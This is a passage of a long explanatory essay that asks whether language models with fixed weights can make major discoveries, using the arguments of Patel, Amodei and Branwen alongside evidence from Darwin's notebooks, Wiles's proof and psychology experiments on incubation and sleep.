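# Whether language models need lasting learning and long incubation to make discoveries

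## What a language model keeps from its own work, and the argument that this blocks discovery

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a letter, it produces a plausible next word, then the one after that. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their developers have trained further to answer questions, write software and work through problems. Researchers now use them in mathematics and the sciences, which has raised the question of whether a language model can make a discovery, meaning a correct result that is new to the world and that experts in the field consider important.

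Human researchers often spend years on one problem, and the work changes them. After release, a language model starts every conversation in the same state. Some writers conclude that such a system will never discover anything important, however much it knows. Whether they are right depends partly on what a model keeps from its own work, an engineering question with a fairly clear answer.

### Weights, context and saved text

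The core of a language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the online AI publication Transformer, defines learning as what happens when the weights change.

Training is the process that changes them. It works on tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text, each about three quarters of an English word. The training program takes a passage that somebody wrote, feeds the network the beginning of it, and has the network assign a probability to every token that could come next. It then looks up the token that did come next and computes an error E, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 makes an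 error of about 0.7; a probability of 0.01 makes one of about 4.6. For each weight w the program calculates how E would rise or fall if w changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small positive number that sets the step size. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, history and a good deal of mathematics, though nobody can point to the weight that stores a given fact. Developers then add rounds of reinforcement learning, which shift the weights towards outputs that score well, either with human raters or when a computer checks the answer.

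All of this happens before release. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and telling a chatbot that it has done a good job does not change them. Developers have reasons not to keep updating them. A network that trains on new material tends to lose what it could do before. Researchers saw this effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and named it catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated itself on whatever people typed could also learn from the worst of it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, adds that the results of safety tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that kept changing. Continual learning is the ability to keep updating the weights from new experience without losing earlier abilities.

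The context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time, varies from one conversation to the next. It contains the user's instructions, any documents that came with them, and the model's own output so far. To produce each token, the computer runs the context through the network, reusing stored intermediate results, and obtains a probability for each candidate. It then picks one and adds it to the end of the context. A model forty pages into a proof behaves differently from the same model on page one because those pages now feed into every step. Researchers call this change in-context learning, and it can be large even though the model's weights stay the same.

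A session is one continuous run of this sort. It can be long. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, could hold about two million tokens in its context, or about 25 novels by *Transformer*'s estimate. But when the session ends, the context is lost and the weights are unchanged. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the result as two superhuman memories, one in the weights and one in the context, with no pathway between them.

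Some of a model's work can still survive if a person or a program saves it as text. Chatbot memory features work this way. The software stores notes about the user in a separate database and adds some of them to the context of a later session. Agents, which are programs that run a model in a loop with tools, can also keep files. Long runs also rely on compaction, which replaces a context that has grown too full with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats compaction and saved notes as functionally the same thing. Both reduce a stretch of work to text, which has no effect until it is back in the context. Even then, the model may use it badly. The same essay describes a trivial note about an apple that Claude ignored and that another model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up. That is one user's experience, but it shows that a stored note is of little use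 to a model that cannot tell when the note matters.

"Memory" may mean the weights, the context or saved text, and many disputes on this subject come from switching between these meanings. For example, a chatbot that greets a user by name has saved text, but the greeting doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

### From a podcast question to an argument about learning

The argument about discovery goes back to an August 2023 interview by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Patel asked Amodei what he made, as a scientist, of the fact that the models had memorised nearly everything people have written down but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the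 same symptom, and would find a cure by connecting them.

Neither the question nor Amodei's answer mentioned learning. He agreed that there had been no big discoveries and attributed this largely to a lack of skill. Citing another podcast host, he described the models of the day as B or B-minus students, and he expected larger models to do better. He could not explain why so much knowledge had not already made up for the lack of skill, saying, "I don't really have an answer to that." He guessed that biology would yield discoveries first because it requires knowing a great many facts, and he thought the models were on the cusp of being able to put those facts together. About ten minutes earlier, he had said that chatbots have no long life of prior experience to draw on. He gave this as one reason they were hard to compare with employees, and neither man returned to it when they discussed discovery.

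*Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the question again. Its writer had quipped in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked for them. The writer was now less sure of this, and relayed Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, proposed an explanation that year in *LLM Daydreaming*. He thought the puzzle was real because tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and he would have expected at least a few breakthroughs, rare as they are. With the right hints, the models came very close to insight. Branwen suggested that they lack two faculties that every human researcher has.

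Continual learning is one of them. He writes that because a model's weights do not change in use, it cannot move far from what it already knows, and that whatever lies close to existing knowledge cannot be very new. He compares the model to a person with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories, and says he knows of no such person in history who produced a major novelty. He thinks this might be a sufficient answer by itself.

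The comparison with amnesia is weak evidence. Severe anterograde amnesia and major discoveries are both rare, so one would expect to find nobody with both even if the condition did no harm to creative work. The condition also usually follows a brain injury or disease, which may do other damage. The likeness is also imperfect in an important way, because a patient with severe amnesia may lose track of a conversation within minutes, whereas a model's context can hold, word for word, more than a person could read in a week.

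Branwen calls the other faculty continual thinking. A human brain keeps working on problems after a person leaves the desk. People solve problems after a break, wake up with ideas, and have thoughts come to them about matters they had not considered for years. Branwen says his essay began this way, as an interruption while he was writing about video games. A language model, by contrast, computes only when prompted. As a remedy, Branwen sketched a background process that would keep pairing stored ideas and saving the interesting combinations.

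A model can learn continually without working between tasks, or the reverse. If its weights changed after every task, it would learn continually even if it did nothing between tasks. A model with fixed weights could run day and night and save what it found in a database. Branwen's remedy could be built the second way, with saved text and no change to the weights, so he cannot be fully convinced that the weights must change.

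Patel (2025) made the case against records in relation to jobs. His June 2025 essay explained why he had come to expect a longer wait for human-level AI. He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small tasks for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and he rated them five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. A human editor becomes very good after some months by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience likes, whereas with a model the user can only rewrite the instructions.

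Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching a child the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing what comes out and adjusting. Suppose the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. That pupil fails too, the teacher improves the notes, and a third comes in. Patel says that no child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

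He agreed that models learn within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were poor, but after he replaced them with his own, its suggestions became useful. The next session, however, began from nothing. Compaction did not reassure him either. He had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo a hard-won improvement from their work together because the summary included the change but not the reason for it.

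The saxophone example probably applies less to mathematics than to laboratory work. Playing an instrument is a bodily skill, and Patel allowed that summaries might work better in software, which is made of text. Mathematics is closer to software. Mathematicians learn from written accounts of where others got stuck, and a graduate student would make little progress without them. Laboratory work is a harder case for summaries. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who spends part of her time looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at a dinner with her said that one could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that she is valuable because nobody has to train a model for each such task. She learns the peculiarities of her laboratory's slides as she works, and she can learn the next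 task the same way.

Writers for the venture capital firm a16z explicitly extend the argument from jobs to discovery on the firm's website. They say in-context learning is enough when the answer, or the pieces of it, already exist somewhere. For "genuine discovery", such as new mathematics, they see a strong case that a model must be able to store what it learns in its weights after release. They report this as a growing belief among some researchers. The belief is also convenient for the firm, which invests in AI companies. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because the pieces of most new theorems did already exist somewhere. Patel's own example from 2023, in which two facts about a symptom add up to a cure, was also a discovery made entirely of existing pieces.

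### The four premises

None of these writers sets the whole argument out in order. Put together from their several contributions, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Major discoveries depend on partial understanding accumulated over a long time.
2. Accumulating it requires a lasting change in the thinker, and records are not enough.
3. Deployed models undergo no such change.
4. Nothing else available to them does the same job.

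Therefore deployed models will not make major discoveries.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

Premise 1 is a claim about the history and psychology of research, and the word "depend" makes it stronger than the observation that discoveries have often taken years. Some of those years may have gone into waiting for results, teaching, or trying wrong approaches one at a time, and a faster worker could get through that part in less time without losing anything. The premise is true only if understanding has to build up slowly, in stages that one cannot skip.

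The amnesiac and the saxophone both concern premise 2, where the disagreement is sharpest. It came up when Patel interviewed Amodei again in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei observed that few people complain that coding agents lack a year's experience at the company. Patel suggested that programming is a special case, because the code itself serves as an outside memory. Amodei took this as a concession, because if a model can do the work after reading the code into its context, then everything a new engineer spends six months learning was already written down. In his view, records are enough when they are complete and the model can take them in. The remaining dispute is over how much of a researcher's half-formed understanding ever gets written down, and whether reading it is as good as having arrived at it oneself.

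Premise 3 is true of ordinary commercial models, but only because their developers choose to freeze them. Branwen points out that neural networks do not have to be frozen, and mentions dynamic evaluation, an old technique for training a model on text as it comes in. Developers can also train a new model on an earlier one's output, so something from the earlier model's work ends up in the new model's weights months later. Whether that counts as one thinker changing over time is partly a matter of definition.

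The remaining premise, premise 4, is the easiest to challenge. It is the claim that nothing can substitute for lasting change, so one working substitute would refute it. There are many candidates, including written notes, programs that search through huge numbers of possible solutions, very long reasoning in one session, thousands of parallel attempts, and a human colleague who does the remembering. Replying that no human has ever made a discovery this way does little to defend the premise, since no human could run a thousand copies of himself.

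Another explanation of the original puzzle doesn't involve memory. In 2023 Amodei thought that the models were not yet good enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He thought that on most useful tasks, models are held back by confusion or by being poor at acting over many steps before they are held back by an inability to learn on the job. If the models lacked skill, discoveries should begin to appear as they get better at reasoning, even with their weights fixed in use, whereas better reasoning should not help much if what they lacked was lasting change.

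### Who believes it, and in what form

People who work on AI or write about it disagree about how serious a barrier the lack of continual learning is. In December 2025, Patel still called the problem his hobby horse and thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem's importance. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. Amodei, by contrast, told Patel in 2026 that "you get most of the way there without it", through broad training and long contexts. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, argues in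 *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the current course of AI progress.

Three of the five run or have founded companies that stand to gain if they are right, so their confidence is weak evidence. The bigger problem is that the five are mostly talking about something other than discovery. Patel wants to know when a model could replace his video editor, and Amodei's "most of the way" refers in part to trillions of dollars in revenue. A model might fail as an employee because it never learns a particular boss's tastes, yet still prove a theorem, and the reverse is also possible.

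The argument about discovery has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is the conclusion stated above, that models that do not change with their work will make no major discovery. The weak version is that these models will need more resources to make discoveries than a system that did change, or that they will make only some kinds of discovery. The weak version does not need premise 4 as written, only the milder claim that the substitutes for lasting change take a lot of resources or do not work everywhere.

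Although Branwen talks of amnesia, his view is closer to the weak version. He thinks novelty can be bought, but that few users will want to pay for it. Going by the human example, he guesses that background thinking might make a model up to twenty times as expensive to use. Amodei leaves some room for the other half of the weak version, the part about kinds. In the 2026 interview, he was almost certain about tasks where a computer can check the result, such as programming, but had a little doubt about tasks that are hard to check. His examples of the latter included a fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method.

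One clear case of a major discovery by a model with fixed weights would refute the strong version, and the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 have made that version harder to defend. No single case can refute the weak version, because testing it requires knowing how much computing and human help a discovery took, how many attempts failed along the way, and what sort of problem it was.

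## What years on one problem give a human researcher

A long struggle is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it seems, because a problem can take years even if the researcher builds nothing up along the way. Suppose a researcher tries one approach a month, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of working, whatever came before it. The average wait is then 100 months, a little over eight years. Better evidence would be a case in which the decisive step used what earlier work had produced. Charles Darwin and the mathematician Andrew Wiles both left enough of a record to check whether this happened.

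### Darwin's notebooks

Darwin came home from the voyage of the *Beagle* in October 1836 and opened his first notebook on the transmutation of species, now called evolution, the following July. The psychologist Howard Gruber analysed the notebooks in *Darwin on Man* (1974). He said in Teachers College, Columbia University's *A Book That Shaped Science* that he found Darwin going through a series of steps in which he "constructed and reconstructed the theory."

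Darwin's first theory was wrong. He supposed that simple living particles, which he called monads, kept arising from lifeless matter and developing into higher forms. Each monad had a limited life span, so all the species descended from it would die out together. He gave this up within months but kept the idea of a branching tree. He drew his most famous tree sketch in this period. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he was trying to work out the balance between the numbers of extinct and living species. Most of his early notes are about heredity and reproduction, where he expected to find the cause of change.

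Early in 1838 Darwin read a pamphlet by the animal breeder John Sebright, who remarked that hard winters and scarce food kill weak animals, with the same effect as selection by a skilful breeder. Darwin noted this idea, which is very close to natural selection, with approval and carried on with his theory of reproduction. In late September he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that the human population tends to grow faster than the food supply. In *Notebook D* he wrote of a force "like a hundred thousand wedges" pushing adapted structures into the gaps in nature. He dropped his theory of reproduction. By 4 October, in *Notebook E*, he was defending "my theory" against the objection that nobody had seen species change much in historical times.

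By then he had a tree of descent, a good knowledge of how breeders work, and at least one failed theory. He had also stopped asking what makes organisms vary and started taking variation for granted and asking which variants survive. He had read nearly the right answer in Sebright half a year earlier, while he was still asking a different question. This is fairly good evidence that something had built up in the meantime, but it isn't proof, because it comes from a single reader and two different texts.

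Darwin kept some of his thinking in notebooks. In December 1856 he went back through them, cut out the useful pages and sorted them into folders by topic. The 1987 edition of *Charles Darwin's Notebooks, 1836-1844* reproduces one such page. He wrote it around September 1837, added a note in the second half of 1838, and 18 years later marked it in crayon for a folder on divergence. The missing pages misled de Beer (1960), who argued in *Darwin's Notebooks on Transmutation of Species* that Darwin had reached natural selection without Malthus, because the notebook that ended on 2 October 1838 seemed to predate his reading of Malthus's essay. The page on Malthus, dated 28 September, was among those Darwin had removed.

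### Wiles and the abandoned approach

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles found it in a library book at the age of ten, tried it as a teenager, and put it aside as a graduate student because the only available methods were 130 years old. Then other people changed the problem. In 1985 Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, with p a prime number, would produce a very strange elliptic curve:

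y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

An elliptic curve is, roughly, an equation that sets y² equal to a cubic expression in x. Work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s led to the conjecture that every such curve with rational coefficients is modular, meaning it corresponds to a function with unusually many symmetries. In the summer of 1986, Kenneth Ribet proved that Frey's curve could not be modular. Proving the conjecture, even just for the class of curves that includes Frey's, would therefore prove Fermat's theorem.

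Wiles (1995) ends the introduction to *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* with a dated account of how he found the proof. He studied each elliptic curve through its representations, one for each prime, which are algebraic descriptions of how certain symmetries rearrange some of the curve's points. He spent several months on the prime 2 before he saw that, with the prime 3, an existing theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell would give him his starting point. In the late 1980s he restated the problem as a comparison of two rings, systems whose elements one can add and multiply. One ring describes all the representations of the right kind, and the other describes those that come from modular forms. If the rings match, the curves are modular.

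For a long time the new version looked no easier. That changed in the spring of 1991, when he found that he could test for a match by comparing two invariants, quantities computed from the rings. The clue came from a paper on commutative algebra that had impressed him some years earlier. The test also gave him a partial result, the first proof that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves are modular.

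Wiles still had to bound the size of an object called a Selmer group. He had been trying to do this with auxiliary primes, extra primes he brought into the problem to get more control over it. In August 1991 he learned of a promising new method by Matthias Flach, put his own approach aside, and worked on extending Flach's. In May 1993 he learned from a construction in a paper by Barry Mazur how to deal with the last few families of curves by switching from the prime 3 to the prime 5. He announced the proof in Cambridge that June.

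Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, spent July and August checking the manuscript line by line and e-mailing questions. In the NOVA television documentary *The Proof* (1997), Katz recalls a question that Wiles could not answer to Katz's satisfaction. It exposed a fundamental error in the extension of Flach's method, which both men had missed when Wiles lectured on it that spring. Wiles tried one modification after another through the autumn. His former student Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994, and the two later tried a new argument using the prime 2, but it reached a dead end in late August. In September Wiles took a last look at Flach's method, mainly to state exactly why it failed. On 19 September he suddenly saw that his own approach, which he had dropped in 1991, would work.

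The old argument had not been ready to work in 1991. It now relied on a special class of auxiliary primes, whose importance Wiles had noticed only in the autumn of 1992, while trying to extend Flach's method. He had moved them into the old argument "almost unconsciously" when he explained part of it in a lecture at Princeton. The argument also relied on a result that Ehud de Shalit had described to him at the Cambridge conference, and on an idea about infinite sequences of primes from his own earlier research. So his failed attempt to extend Flach's method supplied part of the successful proof, which would not have happened if his attempts had been independent draws. I know of no better evidence for premise 1 than this repair.

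Some of what Wiles learned, such as which approaches fail, could be written down as a list. In *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016), he compares a mathematician to a squirrel that runs up one tall tree after another looking for nuts, and says the crucial thing is to rule out the wrong trees. He also says that it takes many years to build up an intuition for what a solution will depend on, and such an intuition is much harder to write down. His account is retrospective, so it may make his progress look more direct than it was. Darwin's notebooks are better evidence in this respect, because he wrote them before he knew the answer.

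### Chunks and the ten-year rule

Psychologists have measured something like this intuition in chess players. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. His advantage came from having learned to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, which Chase and Simon called chunks, rather than from a better memory in general. A few chunks covered most of a real position, and they estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of them.

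Learning so many takes a long time. Simon and Chase noted that hardly anyone had become a chess grandmaster in less than about ten years. John Hayes found a similar pattern among 76 classical composers. He counted a work as notable if a catalogue listed at least five recordings of it. Of more than 500 notable works, only three came before the composer's tenth year of serious musical study, and those came in the eighth and ninth years.

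These findings are about whole careers. They suggest that people need long training before they produce important work, but composers don't spend their first ten years on a single piece. A language model's training before release roughly corresponds to that period, so the ten-year rule gives no reason to think that a model must keep changing after release. The rule is also only an average. Dean Simonton, who studied composers and scientists, found that preparation time varied widely and that the most eminent composers tended to need less of it. He also found that the share of a person's works that succeed stays roughly constant over a career, whereas it should rise if experience kept improving people's chances.

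### Calendar time, thinking time and waiting

In an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize, Wiles counts five years to the reduction of 1991, two more to the announcement, and about one to the repair. For most of that time he thought about little else. He told NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that he woke up and went to sleep with the problem, and that only his children could distract him. But he also had other duties as a professor, and part of the proof had to wait for other people. In the autumn of 1989 he gave a piece of the theory to his student Ravi Ramakrishna, who finished developing it two years later, and Flach's method did not exist when Wiles began.

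For Fermat's Last Theorem, the decade before 1986 was nearly all waiting. Ribet's proof ended the wait, but a small oversight had delayed it. He told NOVA that he was still trying to generalise his argument when Mazur pointed out, over coffee, that he had already done it.

Darwin read Malthus about 14 months after starting his first notebook on species, and during those months he was also writing up his voyage and doing geology. Another 21 years passed before he published *On the Origin of Species*, and he spent eight of them largely on barnacles. These dates don't show how many hours of thought his discovery required. Some of the time away from the problem may have helped, as breaks and sleep are supposed to, but a biography can't establish whether it did.

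### Quick discoveries and famous stories

Some discoveries took very little time. In 2018 Lisa Piccirillo, a graduate student at the University of Texas, heard at a conference about a question on the Conway knot that had been open for about fifty years. She answered it in less than a week, working in the evenings. Her tools came from her doctoral research, so she drew on years of learning, but hardly any of it was about the Conway knot. Niels Henrik Abel, working in near isolation in Oslo, was 21 when he proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree, which settled a problem almost 300 years old. As Raussen points out to Wiles, Abel had at first believed that he had found such a formula.

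A quick discovery can also follow years of preparation. Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection during a fever in 1858 and wrote it up within days, but he had been puzzling over the origin of species for more than ten years.

Famous stories make slow work look more necessary than it is. Fermat's Last Theorem was famous because people had failed to prove it for 350 years. If somebody had proved it in an afternoon in 1640, it would not have become famous. The people in these stories are also selected for having succeeded. Wiles told Raussen that even very distinguished mathematicians had "come to grief" on Fermat, and they too had collected failed routes and partial results. Measuring how much the years contribute would require the success rate of everybody who put them in, and nobody has that figure.

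Premise 1 is false if it means that every major discovery needs years of work on the problem itself. Piccirillo solved her problem in a week, which is a counterexample if her theorem counts as major. The premise is much more plausible if it means that discoveries need years of general expertise, and that some very hard problems, where each step depends on the last, need years of work themselves.

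### What amnesia can and cannot tell us

Branwen remarks in *LLM Daydreaming* that no one with anterograde amnesia has produced a major novelty. In a related study, *Hippocampal amnesia disrupts creative thinking*, Duff, Kurczek and colleagues (2013) tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. People need the hippocampus to form new memories of facts and events. All five had memory scores at least 25 points below their IQs, on scales where the average is 100. They took the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which give people a few minutes for tasks such as listing unusual uses for an ordinary object or turning a few lines into a picture. Scorers then count the ideas and rate their originality.

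The patients did worse than matched healthy people on both the verbal and the drawing tests. In later work, the same five patients did worse than five matched controls at finding a word that goes with three others, such as "article" for "newspaper", "definite" and "clipping". Groups this small are enough to detect a large deficit but not to measure it precisely.

This supports Branwen less than it first seems to, because the tasks last only minutes, so the patients can hardly have failed them for lack of understanding built up over months. Duff and colleagues think that the hippocampus helps people combine memories they already have. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, a review, supports this view, reporting that such patients also describe imaginary scenes in less detail and in a more fragmented way. If amnesic patients have trouble combining old ideas,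 that alone could explain why none of them has made a great discovery, however important lasting learning is. Freezing a model's weights does no comparable damage, since the model keeps whatever ability to combine ideas it gained in training.

The illness may also take away knowledge. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* describes LSJ, an illustrator who had drawn covers for the *New Yorker*. At 57 she caught encephalitis, which destroyed about 96% of her left hippocampus, all of her right one, and much of the surrounding tissue. She lost much of her general knowledge, including her knowledge of art. A fair human comparison for a language model would be someone with intact knowledge and reasoning who forgot each project when it ended but could reread a full transcript, and none of these patients is close to that.

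## What experiments show about breaks, sleep and sudden insight

In *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the best-known description of an idea arriving during a break. Around 1880, he spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. One night, after drinking coffee, he lay awake, and by morning he had established that the functions, which he named Fuchsian, did exist. Later he left his home in Caen for a geological excursion, and the travelling put mathematics out of his mind. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. *Henri Poincaré*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, links this account to a modern theory that people keep thinking about a problem unconsciously.

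Poincaré thought that ideas that came to him after a rest were probably the result of unconscious work, though he allowed that rest might simply refresh a tired mind. He also wrote that such ideas come only after days of deliberate effort that seem to have led nowhere. His account is limited as evidence because he published it nearly thirty years after the events, and nobody recorded how often he took a break and had no ideas.

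In *The Art of Thought* (1926), the English social psychologist Graham Wallas drew four stages from accounts like these. In preparation, a person works on the problem deliberately; in incubation, they leave it alone; in illumination, the idea arrives; and in verification, they check it. A language model can prepare and verify, but Branwen found that it lacks incubation. How much it loses without that stage depends on what a break does for people.

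### Measuring the effect of a break

In the standard experiment, one group works on a problem, takes a break and returns to it. A control group works for the same total time without the break. If the first group solves more, psychologists call the difference an incubation effect.

*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an early experiment in which the psychologist Jeanne Silveira used the cheap necklace problem. The solver has four chains of three links each and must join them into one closed necklace for 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. Most people begin by joining the chains end to end, which means opening four links and spending 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart completely and use its three links to connect the other three chains. Silveira interrupted people after they got stuck and gave some of them a four-hour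 break. In the figures that textbooks usually quote, 55% of the control group solved the problem, against 85% of those who had the long break. When people returned from the break, they still had to search for the answer, and they resumed from the same sheet of notes.

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of 117 such studies and found an average effect of d = 0.29, according to Gilhooly's *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (2016). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At 0.29, a randomly chosen person who took a break would score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

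The effect varied widely between tasks. It was roughly 0.65 for tasks with many acceptable answers (divergent tasks), such as thinking of uses for a brick, and smaller for puzzles with one solution. People gained more from a break when they had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when the experimenters filled the break with demanding work. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did.

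In *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) combined 195 measured effects from 52 studies of creative tasks and found an average effect of d = 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). Averages like these tend to overstate the true effect because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Even so, breaks probably help a little, but the average effect is far too small to suggest that discovery requires them.

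### Rival explanations

One explanation is that breaks weaken fixation, in which a solver stays stuck on a wrong approach or a misleading clue. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship tested this in the late 1980s with picture puzzles and misleading clues. They retested people on the puzzles they had failed, either at once or after several minutes. Those who waited solved more of the puzzles and remembered fewer of the misleading clues. If this explanation is right, a break should help most after a bad start, and a longer break should help more because people forget more. *The incubation effect of creative thinking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this explanation from a similar one, in which a false assumption disappears suddenly once attention moves elsewhere, so the length of the break should not matter.

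Spreading activation is a more active process, in which thinking of one word makes related words easier to retrieve for a while. If this effect keeps spreading through memory during a break, a distant association may eventually become strong enough to notice. This idea fits the three-word puzzles that amnesic patients found hard, but it fits the necklace problem less well because no association leads from a chain to the decision to destroy it.

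Chance cues could also explain why breaks help. Someone who has failed at a problem may stay alert to anything that bears on it and come across a useful hint while doing something else. If so, a break in an empty, dark room should help little. Li and colleagues combine cues and spreading activation in one theory, under which a break of medium length is best.

Poincaré preferred the most ambitious theory, which is that people keep reasoning about a problem unconsciously. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued for this too, and suggested that people may reason better that way on complicated questions. In his experiments, people read about a dozen facts on each of several cars or flats. Some then thought about which to choose, while others spent a few minutes on unrelated puzzles, and the distracted people often chose better. Gilhooly cites a meta-analysis of 92 decision studies that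 found a modest benefit from distraction (effect size 0.224). In *On Making the Right Choice* (2015), Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because the benefit came mainly from small studies and did not appear in their own experiment with 399 people. Choosing a car is also a poor model of Poincaré's situation, because the distraction begins before anyone has tried and failed.

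What people do during the break should help decide between these theories. If a break works only by loosening fixation, an absorbing task should work at least as well as an easy one, because it keeps the wrong approach out of mind. If some process continues in the background, an absorbing task should interfere with it. Sio and Ormerod's finding that demanding tasks reduce the benefit therefore favours a background process. So does an experiment in *Inspired by distraction* (Baird and colleagues, 2012), in which people listed unusual uses for objects. Those who did an easy task during the break improved more than those who did a hard task, rested, or took no break.

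This evidence has not held up well. Follow-up studies of the mind-wandering result were inconsistent, and some failed to reproduce it, according to SciTechDaily. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Liu and colleagues found no difference between demanding and easy breaks. They did find that misleading cues changed the size of the effect, which they interpret as a sign that breaks loosen rigid thinking. If an easy task does beat rest, the reason may be that people with nothing to do deliberately go back to the problem and repeat the same mistake. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, a recent defence of unconscious analysis, cites the success of moderately demanding tasks as support, but this explanation fits that result too. Even *Creativity*, a review that Dijksterhuis co-wrote, concedes that the factors known to influence incubation do not settle whether unconscious work is involved.

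Of the four explanations, fixation has the best support when the solver has clearly started wrong. Spreading activation is plausible for word puzzles. The claim that people unconsciously reason their way to a solution has the weakest support, although it would imply the greatest disadvantage for a language model that sits idle between tasks.

### Sleep and the hidden rule

Sleep should be a good place to look for continued processing, since a sleeping person cannot work on a problem deliberately and meets few outside cues. In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues at the University of Lübeck used a task with a hidden shortcut. Participants saw a string of eight digits, each of them 1, 4 or 9, and worked through it from left to right. Two equal digits give the same digit again, and two different digits give the third one. The participant combines each result with the next digit in the string,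 and the seventh result is the answer. Take the string

1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4

The results are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9, so the answer is 9. The experimenters had built every string so that the last three results mirrored the three before them. The second result was always the answer, and anyone who noticed this could stop after the second result.

Sixty-six people practised on 90 strings and returned eight hours later. Of the 22 who had slept, 13 (59%) found the shortcut. Two other groups of 22 had stayed awake, one by day and one by night, and 5 people in each (23%) found it. Further groups slept or stayed awake before seeing the task, and 25% found the shortcut in either case. Sleep helped only people who had already practised, so it had not simply made people sharper. None of those who had practised reported thinking about the task in between. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger,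 Rose and colleagues, 2013) puts the share of people who find the shortcut without sleep's help at about 20%.

Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, gave the same task to 103 people with a break of only 20 minutes. Participants lay back in the dark, holding a bottle that would fall and wake them if they dozed off. The researchers set aside 16 people who had found the shortcut before the break and sorted the rest by brain activity. Of the 24 who reached only N1, the lightest stage of sleep, 20 (83%) later found the shortcut, compared with 15 of the 49 (31%) who stayed awake and 2 of the 14 (14%) who went on to N2, the next stage. The successful nappers had spent about a minute in N1.

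This result did not recur with a different task. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, registered their predictions in advance and used the same 20-minute break. Their 90 participants judged clouds of moving dots and learned which of two buttons to press for each direction of movement. Partway through, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the right button, but nobody told the participants. Among the 68 people the researchers could analyse, 24 of the 28 who had reached N2 had the insight (86%), as did 14 of the 22 who had reached only N1 (64%) and 10 of the 18 who had stayed awake (56%). The difference between N1 and wakefulness could easily have been due to chance.

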